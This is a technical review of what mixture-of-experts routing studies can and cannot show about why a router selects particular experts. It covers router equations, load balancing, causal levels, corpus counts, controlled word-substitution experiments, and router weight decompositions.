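# Expert selection in mixture-of-experts models: what routing studies can and cannot show about its causes

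## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses experts, and what counts as a cause

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. Most large open language models now have this design. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, a small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. Engineers can therefore add parameters without adding much computation per token. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) reports that the open model Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them per token, while Kimi K3, another open model, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion and uses about 104 billion.

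Interpretability researchers want to know what makes the router pick one expert over another. Most early answers came from correlations. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, list studies that relate expert choice to subject matter, part of speech or position in the text, and they describe the correlations as varied and often weak. They also object that this work does not isolate what drives the choice. The router's input vector carries information about language, syntax and meaning, so we should expect routing to correlate with some of it. Whether a better answer is available depends on exactly how the router computes its choice and on what "cause" means.

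### One token through one layer

The model carries a vector for each token, called the hidden state, from the first layer to the last. In Mixtral, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds updates to it, so the hidden state at any depth is the starting vector plus every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

A layer has an attention half followed by a feed-forward half. Attention gathers information from other tokens and adds the result to the token's residual stream. The feed-forward half then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with a router and experts.

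Write $h$ for the hidden state after attention and before normalisation, and $d$ for its length. The layer first rescales it by root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation:

$$x = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each coordinate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the standard design the router and the experts both receive $x$, the hidden state after normalisation. The router is usually a single matrix $W$ with one row $w_i$ per expert, and the router score of expert $i$ is the dot product

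$$s_i = w_i \cdot x$$

Top-k selection keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) adds a detail that most descriptions leave out, a fixed rule for breaking ties. Each selected expert then gets a gate weight, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the expert outputs $E_i(x)$ to the residual stream:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h + y$$

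For example, let $d = 2$, with four experts and $k = 2$, set $\gamma$ to 1, and ignore $\varepsilon$. If $h = (1, 7)$, its root mean square is $\sqrt{(1 + 49)/2} = 5$, so $x = (0.2, 1.4)$.

| Expert | Router row $w_i$ | Router score $s_i$ | Selected | Gate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.6 | yes | 0.45 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 1.8 | yes | 0.55 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 1.2 | no | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1.4 | no | 0 |

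If expert 1 outputs (0, 2) and expert 2 outputs (1, 0), the layer adds (0.55, 0.90) to the hidden state, which becomes (1.55, 7.90). The selection margin, the gap between the scores of the last expert selected and the first one left out, is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4.

Expert selection and gate weights depend only on the differences between scores. As *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to every score changes neither the top-k set nor the softmax (the exponential formula for the gate weights above). A large contribution to a score can therefore be irrelevant to the selection. In the example, the rows for experts 1 and 3 differ by $w_1 - w_3 = (2, 0)$, so the second coordinate of $x$ doesn't affect which of the two scores higher, even though it is seven times as large as the first and contributes most of both scores.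 The length of $h$ doesn't affect the selection either, because normalisation divides it out.

Models differ in how they turn scores into gate weights. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) defines the softmax over all experts instead of only the selected ones, which in the example gives weights of 0.34 and 0.42 that no longer sum to one. According to the formulas in *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 passes each score through a sigmoid function and divides the result by the sum of the results for the selected experts. Its successor replaces the sigmoid with the square root of a softplus, according to the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). All of these functions are increasing, so on their own they don't change the ranking of the experts, only how much each selected expert counts.

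### Shared experts and load balancing

Many models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. They influence what effect the selection of other experts can have, because they supply part of the layer's output whichever routed experts run. Kimi K3 has two shared experts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, which takes the number from the published configuration. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba's Qwen team presented on December 4, 2026, has one, according to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

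| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Share selected | Shared experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 0 | Deng |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 | Engmann and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 1 | Engmann and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 2 | Engmann and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 1 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
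| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 1 | oaoage |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 | SemiAnalysis |

The older models in the upper half are convenient for routing research because they are small enough for a university laboratory to examine in detail. They select a much larger share of their experts than current models do, and results from one group may not apply to the other.

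Routers left to themselves do not spread tokens evenly. They settle on a small subset of experts, and since only the selected experts receive a training signal, the rest stay poor, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains. Developers counter this with load balancing, and the older method is an extra term in the training loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the common form for $n$ experts:

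$$L_{\text{aux}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that select expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and one selection per token, the term equals 1 when the load and the probabilities are even, and 4 when one expert takes everything with full confidence. The developer has to choose its weight. Too small a weight leaves the load uneven, and too large a weight pulls the router away from what would serve prediction best.

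*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang et al., 2024) proposes a way to avoid the trade-off. Each expert gets a bias $b_i$ that is added to its score only for top-k selection, and the gate weights still come from the scores without the bias. After each training batch, the procedure lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a small step and raises that of underloaded ones.

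The two methods differ in a way that matters for studying causes. An auxiliary loss is used only during training, where it shapes the router matrix, so its effect is already part of $W$ in the finished model, while the bias remains as a separate term.

### Causes outside the token's hidden state

If expert 3 in the example has a bias of 0.5 because it was underused in training, its selection score rises to 1.7, which beats expert 1's 1.6. The router now selects experts 2 and 3, a different choice from before, even though the hidden state is identical. Their gate weights are 0.65 and 0.35, computed from the raw scores of 1.8 and 1.2.

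Once training is over, the bias is constant, so it cannot by itself explain why two tokens at the same layer go to different experts. It sets how far an expert must lead on the raw scores to be selected. It also makes the size of the scores matter. If all four raw scores were multiplied by ten, the gap between experts 1 and 3 would become 4, which a bias of 0.5 could not close. A sigmoid or similar function does not affect selection on its own, but it can if the model adds the bias afterwards, because the function compresses some gaps more than others.

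The current large open models use such biases. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a bias step of 0.001 and a weak balance loss (weight 0.0001) that guards against extreme imbalance within a single sequence. Kimi K3 uses a method called Quantile Balancing in the company's announcement (Kimi, 2026). *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes this method as computing the bias updates from quantiles of the margins between routing scores. A researcher who predicts expert selections in these models from $Wx$ alone will get some wrong.

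In DeepSeek-V4's first three mixture-of-experts layers, a fixed hash function assigns experts using only the token's ID in the vocabulary. Neither the hidden state nor the token's context or meaning affects the choice. When the loss spiked during training, the developers stabilized it by temporarily using expert choices computed with an earlier version of the model's parameters. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an older scheme, noisy top-k routing, which adds random noise to the scores before selection.

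The expert that processes a token can also depend on the other tokens in the batch, because some implementations cap the number of tokens an expert may process. If an expert has room for 100 tokens and the router assigns it 101, one is left out, and which one depends on the rest of the batch. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the output of AI services, lists such capacity limits among the reasons why the same prompt can take different experts on different occasions. A cap can change which expert runs without changing the router's ranking, so a study should record which of the two it counts. DeepSeek-V4's developers built kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chip) that give each token a bitwise identical output regardless of its position in a batch. A cap that dropped tokens by position would break that guarantee.

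Numerical precision is the remaining external cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition, which can change with the batch size or the hardware. The differences are usually harmless, but they can change the selection when experts' scores are nearly tied. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes how this discrete switch amplifies a tiny error into a different path of computation. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so the example's margin of 0.4 is safe but a margin of 0.003 would not be. Some developers run the router in 32-bit arithmetic, as in *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (2026).

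How much rounding affects expert selection in practice is less certain. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt in five batch contexts on a dense model, Qwen3-8B, and a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The dense model gave two distinct completions, which first differed at token 58, and the mixture-of-experts model gave four, which first differed at token 13. When the sweep was repeated five times, the counts fell to one and two respectively. The comparison is small, and it does not show whether a switch of expert started the divergence. Rounding errors in earlier computations also alter the hidden state that the router receives, so only the rounding in the router's own multiplication is strictly separate from the hidden state. Researchers should therefore report the selection margin, because an explanation in terms of meaning is weak for a token whose expert was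 decided by a difference in the third decimal place.

### Which cause a study is after

"What causes expert selection?" can stand for several questions, and evidence on one of them is often no help with the others.

Researchers may take a layer's input $x$ as given and ask which of its properties, if changed, would change the top-k set. They can work out much of the answer from the router's weights and the bias before running any experiment. Ye and colleagues, for instance, use the weights to split the hidden state into a router-visible part and a router-blind part that adds nothing to that layer's scores.

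Researchers may instead study where that input came from. The hidden state $x$ is a sum of contributions from the token's embedding (its starting vector) and from attention and experts in earlier layers. One can know exactly which direction in $x$ favours expert 1 without knowing which earlier component added it, or which word of the text led it to do so.

Researchers can also treat the selection as a cause and study how it affects the model's output. Engmann and colleagues do this by switching off selected experts and measuring the change in the model's prediction. An expert's effect on the next token can be large or almost zero, whether it was selected by a wide margin or a narrow one.

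In LatentMoE, the design that Kimi K3 builds on, the router and the routed experts use different inputs even within the same layer. The router uses the full vector, which has 7,168 entries in Kimi K3, while the routed experts use a compressed version with 3,584. Some of the information that determines the selection may therefore never reach the selected experts.

A study needs to define the outcome as carefully as the cause. The outcome could be the top-scoring expert, the whole selected set, the presence of one particular expert, or a gate weight. In the example with the bias, the selected set changes but expert 2 ranks first both before and after, so a study of top-1 choices would record no change.

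### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which differ in what one must do or know to answer them. All three apply naturally to routing.

An association is a pattern of things occurring together in observed data. An example is the claim that tokens in Python code go to expert 17 more often than tokens in news articles do. Researchers can support this claim by running the model on both kinds of text and counting how often tokens from each go to expert 17.

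An interventional claim is about what happens when someone changes part of the model, for example that adding a certain direction to the hidden state at layer 10 raises the share of tokens that select expert 17. In Pearl's "do" notation, this claim is about $p(\text{expert 17} \mid do(h := h + \alpha v))$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Counting how often tokens select each expert cannot establish such a claim. Code differs from news in vocabulary, punctuation and layout, and any one of these might cause the difference in routing while the others are only correlated with it.

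A counterfactual claim is about how one past case would have gone if something had been different. For example, a colon in a particular prompt went to expert 17, but would have gone to expert 4 if its hidden state had lacked a certain direction. An average over many prompts can't establish this, because an edit can raise the share of tokens sent to expert 17 without changing where this colon goes.

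In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to research on language models and hold that evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next. For example, if activity in a layer predicts that a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not produce the refusal, because something earlier may influence both the activity and the refusal. Claims about how a model works should therefore rest on interventions if they are to hold beyond the prompts tested. Interventions have limits too, since an edit that changes behaviour shows that the edited component is enough to shift it, but not whether the component is necessary or whether other components could do the same.

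In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This figure is uncertain because the annotators inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's young terminology rather than unreliable findings. Engmann and colleagues see the same problem in work on mixture-of-experts models, where engineers use routing statistics, a form of association, to predict what will happen when they remove an expert.

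Joshi and colleagues discuss the view, which they attribute to Nanda and others, that a method doesn't need to identify causes if it works. On this view, researchers should pick measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal and judge methods by success on them. That seems right for some purposes. An engineer who wants to load expert weights into memory ahead of time needs a good forecast of the selection but doesn't need to know its cause. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a stand-in task is informative only to the extent that it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere. Those alternatives matter for any claim about why a router behaves as it does.

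Routing has an advantage over most subjects in interpretability because its last step, from $x$ to the selected set, is a known equation. Anyone with the weights can calculate how an edit to $x$ would change the scores, for a single token as well as on average, and the result is as reliable as an experiment. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and they list it as an open question when an edit to a model's internals amounts to a true counterfactual. That concern matters little for a claim about vectors at one layer, provided one states what stays fixed, but it applies fully to a claim about a concept. "Had this token not been code" does not specify an edit to $x$, since many edits might fit that description, and they need not lead to the same expert.

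### Direct and total effect

The known equation covers a single step. To measure how an earlier contribution affects a router score, one has to decide how to treat the computation in between, and there are two standard choices. The direct effect is the change in the score when one alters the contribution and holds everything in between fixed. The total effect is the change when one alters the contribution and reruns all later computation.

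Suppose that in the example an earlier layer wrote $a = (2, 0)$ into the residual stream, and everything else sums to (−1, 7). If we remove $a$ and hold the rest fixed, the hidden state before normalisation becomes (−1, 7), its root mean square is still 5, and the scores of experts 1 to 4 become 1.2, 1.0, 1.6 and −1.4. The direct effect of the removal on expert 2's score is −0.8, and expert 3 replaces it in the selected set. If we then rerun the intervening layers and one of them responds to the missing contribution by writing (2, 0) itself, the hidden state returns to (1, 7), the original selection is restored, and the total effect is zero.

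A contribution can also affect the scores only indirectly. It may lie in a direction that this router does not read, so its direct effect is zero, while an attention layer in between picks it up and writes something that the router does read. Neither effect is the single correct measure, because the direct effect describes how a score is made up when the router chooses, while the total effect describes how the choice would change if the contribution had never been there.

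Normalisation complicates both. Removing a contribution usually changes the root mean square, by which the model divides, and so rescales everything that remains. A study can either recompute this divisor or freeze it at its old value. The example avoids the issue only because (1, 7) and (−1, 7) have the same length. In mixture-of-experts models, total effects are also complicated by the routers in between, which may select different experts when the model is rerun. Part of the measured effect may then come from a change of experts several layers earlier. A researcher who freezes those selections measures something between a direct and a total effect.

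Some recent models no longer have a simple residual stream that adds up all earlier contributions uniformly. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel streams and feeds each layer a weighted mixture of them, with weights that depend partly on the streams' current contents. Kimi K3 retrieves selectively from earlier depths. The router's input in these models is still a combination of earlier contributions, but the coefficients vary from token to token, and removing one contribution can change the coefficients of the others. A contribution's direct effect therefore has no definite value until the researcher specifies whether the coefficients are also held fixed.

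## Counting which tokens go to which experts, and changing the text

The simplest way to study expert selection is to run a model on a large body of text, record which experts each token goes to, and compare the counts for different kinds of token. This method requires neither the router's weights nor a theory of the hidden state, and it produced most of the early evidence. The results seemed to conflict. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one camp that believes experts specialize in broad subjects such as coding or biology, and another that believes they mostly handle surface syntax.

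### Counts by subject and by token

In *Mixtral of Experts*, the paper that introduced Mixtral 8x7B, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that had specialized in a subject. They ran the model on parts of the Pile, a public collection of texts sorted by source, and measured the share of tokens that selected each expert at the first layer, a middle layer and the last. To their surprise, the distribution of experts was very similar for physics and maths papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic maths problems differed slightly. They did see some signs that expert selection followed syntax. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, and so did indentation.

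*OpenMoE* (2024) reports similar counts for a model with 32 experts per layer, mostly at its third mixture-of-experts layer. Again, the counts varied little by subject or programming language, although they varied more by natural language. Individual tokens were much more concentrated. The token "ed" went to the same few experts even though it can end many different words. The paper calls this "context-independent specialization" and concludes that the model routes by token ID instead of by high-level meaning. This also explained an apparent subject preference. Expert 21 received more code and maths than other text because it tended to receive "=", "and" and line breaks, which are common in both.

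Suppose an expert takes 90% of line breaks and 10% of all other tokens, whatever the text is about. If line breaks make up 20% of the tokens in code and 5% in prose, the expert receives 26% of code tokens and 14% of prose tokens. A count by subject would make it look like a code expert, even though the subject doesn't affect where any given token goes. Ruling this out requires comparing the same token across subjects.

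*OLMoE* (2024) counts in both ways. For an expert $E$, a domain $D$ and a vocabulary entry $v$, it defines

$$\text{domain specialization} = \frac{N_{E,D}}{N_D}, \qquad \text{vocabulary specialization} = \frac{N_{E,v}}{N_v}$$

where $N_D$ is the number of tokens from the domain, $N_{E,D}$ is the number of those that select the expert, and the second ratio does the same for all occurrences of one token. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so even routing would give 12.5%. One expert in the first layer received nearly all tokens from arXiv papers, while general web text spread much more evenly. The same count on Mixtral stayed close to its even baseline of 25% in every domain. The OLMoE team suspects that Mixtral's developers made its experts by copying one dense network, which would have left them too similar to specialize much. *OpenMoE* gives the same explanation for the weak token effect in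 Mixtral. If it is right, the missing subject pattern in 2024 was partly a peculiarity of one model.

*OLMoE* reports that at layer 7, the router's first choice for "brother" was one particular expert 91% of the time, and "father" and "daughter" mostly went there too. In later layers, the first choice tracked the token the model was about to predict more closely than the token it had just received. *OLMoE* says that the upcoming token "decides" more of the routing, but that can't be literally right, because the model computes its prediction after the routing. More likely, the hidden state already contains much of what will determine the prediction, and the router responds to some of that.

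Both papers found that expert selections settle early in training. After 1% of OLMoE's pretraining, about 60% of the selected experts already matched those of the finished model. *OpenMoE* suggests that once an expert has learned to process a token, sending that token to a different expert raises the loss, so training preserves the assignment. This hypothesis addresses how the router developed, not what it responds to now.

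More recent counts find that experts have a limited preference for particular subjects. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, compared emotion classification, general knowledge questions and school maths in three models and found that most experts had little preference for any of them. Their comparison between models is hard to use because high values of their score mark specialists, yet they interpret Mixtral's unusually low values as strong specialization. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) guards better against chance patterns. It uses one set of texts to identify experts that hold a disproportionate share of a domain's important neurons, then counts routing on another set. Those experts' share of tokens was 3.65 to 26.01 percentage points higher on their own domain than on others, though they still served several domains.

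### Parts of speech and position

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested the syntactic hypothesis on six models, using 5,000 English sentences with grammatical labels. For a model that routes each token to k experts, they found the k experts at each layer that received the most tokens of a given part of speech, and computed their combined share. This share averaged 50% in Mixtral, against 25% under even routing, and 49% in OLMoE, against 12.5%. Some of the gap would appear even if grammar had no influence, because the busiest experts are picked after the count, and an expert may be busy for every part of speech. Their other measure, which avoids this problem by comparing each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the whole corpus, also showed differences.

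They then trained a classifier to predict a token's part of speech from its expert path, the sequence of experts it visits across layers. Accuracy ranged from 75% for OLMoE to 89% for Phi-3.5-MoE. But guessing the most common part of speech for each word form was right 91% of the time, so the results are compatible with routers that respond to word identity and not to grammar. The classifier may also have been helped by the data split, since pieces of one word could end up in both the training and test data. Words like "run", which can be a noun or a verb, would be a better test.

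A token's position in the text may also affect which expert it goes to. In Mixtral's first layer, Jiang and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert about 14% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected by chance. At layer 15 the figure was 24% to 28%, depending on the source of the text. In *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025) found longer runs of the same expert than chance would produce in OLMoE and in Switch, an older Google model, and they argue that routers use position as well as meaning. Runs are weak evidence for this, because neighbouring tokens also share a sentence, a subject and usually a language. Bershatsky and Oseledets also trained a classifier on the router's input at OLMoE's first layer, and it could tell the first half of a 256-token sequence from the second with 92% accuracy. Like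 all such probes, this shows that the router could use position but not that it does.

Position can also affect the counts through the capacity limits described in the previous section. OpenMoE has such a limit, and the experts chosen for tokens late in a sequence are more likely to be full already. On multilingual and instruction-following data, the model dropped a large share of these late tokens.

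### Why almost any property of the text can track the choice

As Ye and colleagues pointed out, the router's input encodes language, syntax and meaning together, so we should expect most of these correlations whichever of them the router uses. Any property can correlate with expert selection if the hidden state encodes it, or if it often occurs with another property that the hidden state encodes.

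Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give this a mathematical form. The router is a matrix $W$, so for two tokens $a$ and $b$ at the same layer,

$$\lVert W x_a - W x_b \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert x_a - x_b \rVert$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Tokens with nearly the same hidden state after normalisation must get nearly the same scores. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version, which uses the directions in which the hidden states of real text vary most, and they checked it on five models. Pairs with similar hidden states did get similar scores, while pairs with different hidden states could get either similar or different ones.

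They conclude that similarity of hidden states is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage. Their own measurements support only sufficiency, because different hidden states often produced similar scores. Even sufficiency is limited, because two tokens with almost equal scores can go to different experts when the selection margin is small.

Suppose the hidden states of tokens from legal texts form a cluster. These tokens will tend to share experts even if the router responds to only one of the many directions in which the cluster differs from other text. A router with random weights would also separate legal tokens from others to some degree, so it would be a useful baseline for corpus counts. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of a correlation reflects anything the router learned.

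The selections also carry a lot of information about the text. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, cite an experiment by Nuriyev and Kulp that recovered 91.2% of input tokens from expert selections alone. Anyone who can recover the tokens can also recover the language, most parts of speech and much of the subject. Predicting one of these properties accurately from the selections is therefore poor evidence that the router depends on that property in particular.

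### Same token, different context

Researchers can learn more by comparing texts that differ in a known way. Wang and colleagues placed the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context, then compared which experts OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b selected for it. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. This contradicts *OpenMoE*'s claim that expert selection does not depend on context. Wang and colleagues suspect that the OpenMoE model had not trained for long enough.

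Hayashi and colleagues measured the same thing on a larger scale. They repeatedly gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 routed experts, a single prompt to write a sorting function in C, and analysed 851 completed programs. They grouped programs that compiled to identical assembly code and aligned their tokens. They then computed the Jaccard similarity of the two expert sets for each pair of aligned tokens, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. A value of 0.65 corresponds to about six shared experts out of eight, and random selection would give 0.016.

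| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.087 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.223 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.194 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.207 |
| Average over all layers | 0.649 | 0.179 |

Token identity strongly affects expert selection at every layer, but most at the first. In the middle layers, different tokens in similar surroundings share more experts. Context also affects which experts identical tokens go to. Their average expert overlap fell from 0.649 to 0.483 when the two programs compiled to different assembly code. In 20 pairs of programs that split at a known point, the overlap for identical tokens fell from 0.578 just after the split to 0.294 200 tokens later. All of these programs were responses to one prompt, so context would probably have a larger effect across unrelated texts.

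Translation allows the opposite comparison, in which the meaning stays roughly the same and the wording changes. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran four models on the same passages in English and 12 other languages. They averaged the routing weights over each passage and measured how far each language diverged from English. The divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle, most clearly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMoE, whose training data was English, showed this pattern only for languages it could partly handle, such as French and Chinese. When Bandarkar and colleagues compared medical and mathematical texts with general ones, they found a weaker pattern in the opposite direction, with the most divergence in the middle layers. A translation changes every token, the word order and often the script, so the comparison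 cannot say which of these moved the routing. (They also steered the routers directly, which is a separate kind of evidence.)

### Changing a word or its meaning

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) ran the most tightly controlled version of this test in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. Their first experiment keeps a word the same and changes its context. It uses 1,000 sentence pairs from the Words-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, used in either the same sense or different senses. For example, "carry" has different senses in a sentence about camping gear and one about sound carrying over water. Their second experiment replaces a single word in a sentence with either a near-synonym or a word that means something else. For example, in a sentence that calls a show "glorious", it replaces that word with "splendid" or "notable".

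In both experiments the prompt asked the model to define the word in its context and supplied the opening of the reply, which ended on that word. In the first experiment the final word and the wording just before it were therefore identical for both sentences of a pair, and the original sentence could affect that word's routing only through attention. Olson and colleagues compared the selected experts with a score that corrects for chance:

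$$\text{overlap} = \frac{o/k - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

Here $o$ is the number of shared experts, $k$ the number selected and $N$ the total. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256, so four shared experts give 0.48. In Mixtral, one shared expert out of two gives 0.33. The correction assumes that all experts are selected equally often, which is false in practice. But it subtracts the same amount from both kinds of pair, so the error doesn't create a difference between them.

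The six models were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two sizes of Mixtral and two Llama 4 models. In each, overlap was higher when the word kept its sense (p < 0.001, averaged over layers), and also when the substitute was a near-synonym (p < 0.0001). The gap was small, a few hundredths on a scale where 1 means identical sets, and was generally largest in the middle layers. In DeepSeek-R1, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.4 of an expert out of eight. Olson and colleagues also report that larger models have larger gaps, with Llama-4 Scout as an exception, but the six models come from three families and differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that size is the reason.

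Unlike corpus counts, these experiments can show that a change in the text caused a change in expert selection, because a model gives the same result for the same input, apart from rounding. For a given pair of sentences, they also show which experts the model would have selected with the other text. They measure a total effect, since the new text alters every earlier layer, including the experts selected there.

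It's less clear which property of the text was responsible. Two sentences in which "carry" means transport are likely to resemble each other in other ways, because both may mention people, objects and journeys. The router could be responding to those similarities rather than to the word's sense. A near-synonym probably also has a more similar embedding than an unrelated word, and it may be closer in frequency or length. Future studies could reduce this problem by matching the pairs on shared vocabulary and grammar.

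Even with better matching, changing the text would not identify the internal feature that affects the selection. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, only the first coordinate of $x$ affects which of experts 1 and 3 scores higher. Suppose a change of sense moves both coordinates, and the second carries most of the information about the sense. The selection may then change with the sense even though the second coordinate doesn't affect it. An experiment that only edits text would give the same result if the two coordinates swapped roles.

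### When the cause is known by construction

Nobody has a full list of the factors that produced a natural text. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, avoided this problem by generating data from hidden causes they defined themselves. Each example starts from one of 32 causes, which are grouped into eight broader domains. The cause makes 18 bits of a 256-bit observation likely to be on (85% each, against 2% for the rest), and it separately makes certain bits of a 128-bit target likely to be on. The model has to predict the target from the observation without ever seeing the cause's label. The routed models have 32 experts per layer and select four.

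Mankash and colleagues then measured the mutual information between the cause $C$ and the selected experts $R$:

$$I(C;R) = \sum_{c,r} p(c,r)\,\ln\frac{p(c,r)}{p(c)\,p(r)}$$

This is zero if the selection is independent of the cause. If the causes are equally common, its maximum is $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), reached when the selected experts identify the cause perfectly. The standard mixture-of-experts models averaged 2.97, so the selected experts came close to identifying the cause.

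In this task the association does reflect causation, because the hidden cause produces the observation and the observation determines the route. But the mutual information doesn't show which bits the router depends on. Checking whether at least two of three particular bits are on would detect a cause in about 94% of its examples, and there are 18 bits to choose from. Two routers could therefore depend on entirely different bits and have almost the same mutual information.

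Mutual information also doesn't identify the right level of description. If the causes are equally common and the domains equal in size, a value of 2.97 nats for the causes implies at least 1.58 for the eight domains, out of a possible 2.08. A researcher with labels only for the domains would therefore find strong "domain specialization" even if the router distinguished individual causes and nothing in it corresponded to a domain. Counts by subject in natural text can mislead in the same way.

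A low value can also mislead. In a separate task, Mankash and colleagues had a model reconstruct inputs with 16 clusters of features and varied the weight of the load-balancing loss. The model used their own design, in which each expert writes to a separate part of the output vector.

| Weight of balancing loss | Mutual information (nats) | Inputs reconstructed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 97.3% |
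| 0.0001 | 1.56 | 97.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 96.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 94.7% |

Without the balancing loss, the routes contained almost no information about the cluster, probably because nearly every input went to the same two experts. The model clearly had the information, since it reconstructed its inputs about as well as it did with the smallest balancing loss. Mutual information therefore depends partly on how the developers balanced the load, and a low value doesn't show that the hidden state lacks the property.

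Results on the main task also show that similar routing can have different consequences. The standard design and the one with separate outputs had almost equal mutual information (2.97 and 3.01) and equal accuracy. But when Mankash and colleagues set one expert-sized slice of the hidden state to zero, the damage affected fewer causes in the design with separate outputs.

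## What the router's weights prove about the information it can use

The experiments on "carry" and "apple" show that a change of context can change the selected experts, but not which part of the hidden state is responsible. The router's weights narrow this down before anyone runs the model. A router that multiplies its input by a matrix responds to at most as many independent directions as it has experts, and a change orthogonal to all of them does not affect its scores. Ye and colleagues used this to separate the part of the hidden state that can affect the scores from the rest.

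### The visible and the blind part

The router matrix $W$ (Ye and colleagues write $R$) has one row for each of $N$ experts and one column for each of the $d$ entries of the hidden state. Its singular value decomposition is

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of hidden states. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds a positive singular value for each of these directions, which measures how strongly the scores respond to it. $U$ distributes the responses over the experts. Directions with a singular value of zero are omitted, so $V$ has at most $N$ columns.

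The matrix $P = VV^\top$ projects any hidden state onto the directions that remain. $Px$ is the router-visible part and $(I - P)x$ is the router-blind part. They are perpendicular and add up to $x$. The blind part contributes nothing to the scores:

$$W(I - P)x = U\Sigma V^\top (I - VV^\top)x = U\Sigma (V^\top - V^\top V V^\top)x = 0$$

The last step uses $V^\top V = I$, which holds because the columns of $V$ are perpendicular and have length one. The result is an identity, so it holds for every token and needs no statistics. Any nonzero change in the visible part alters at least one score, and the visible part can be calculated from the full set of scores.

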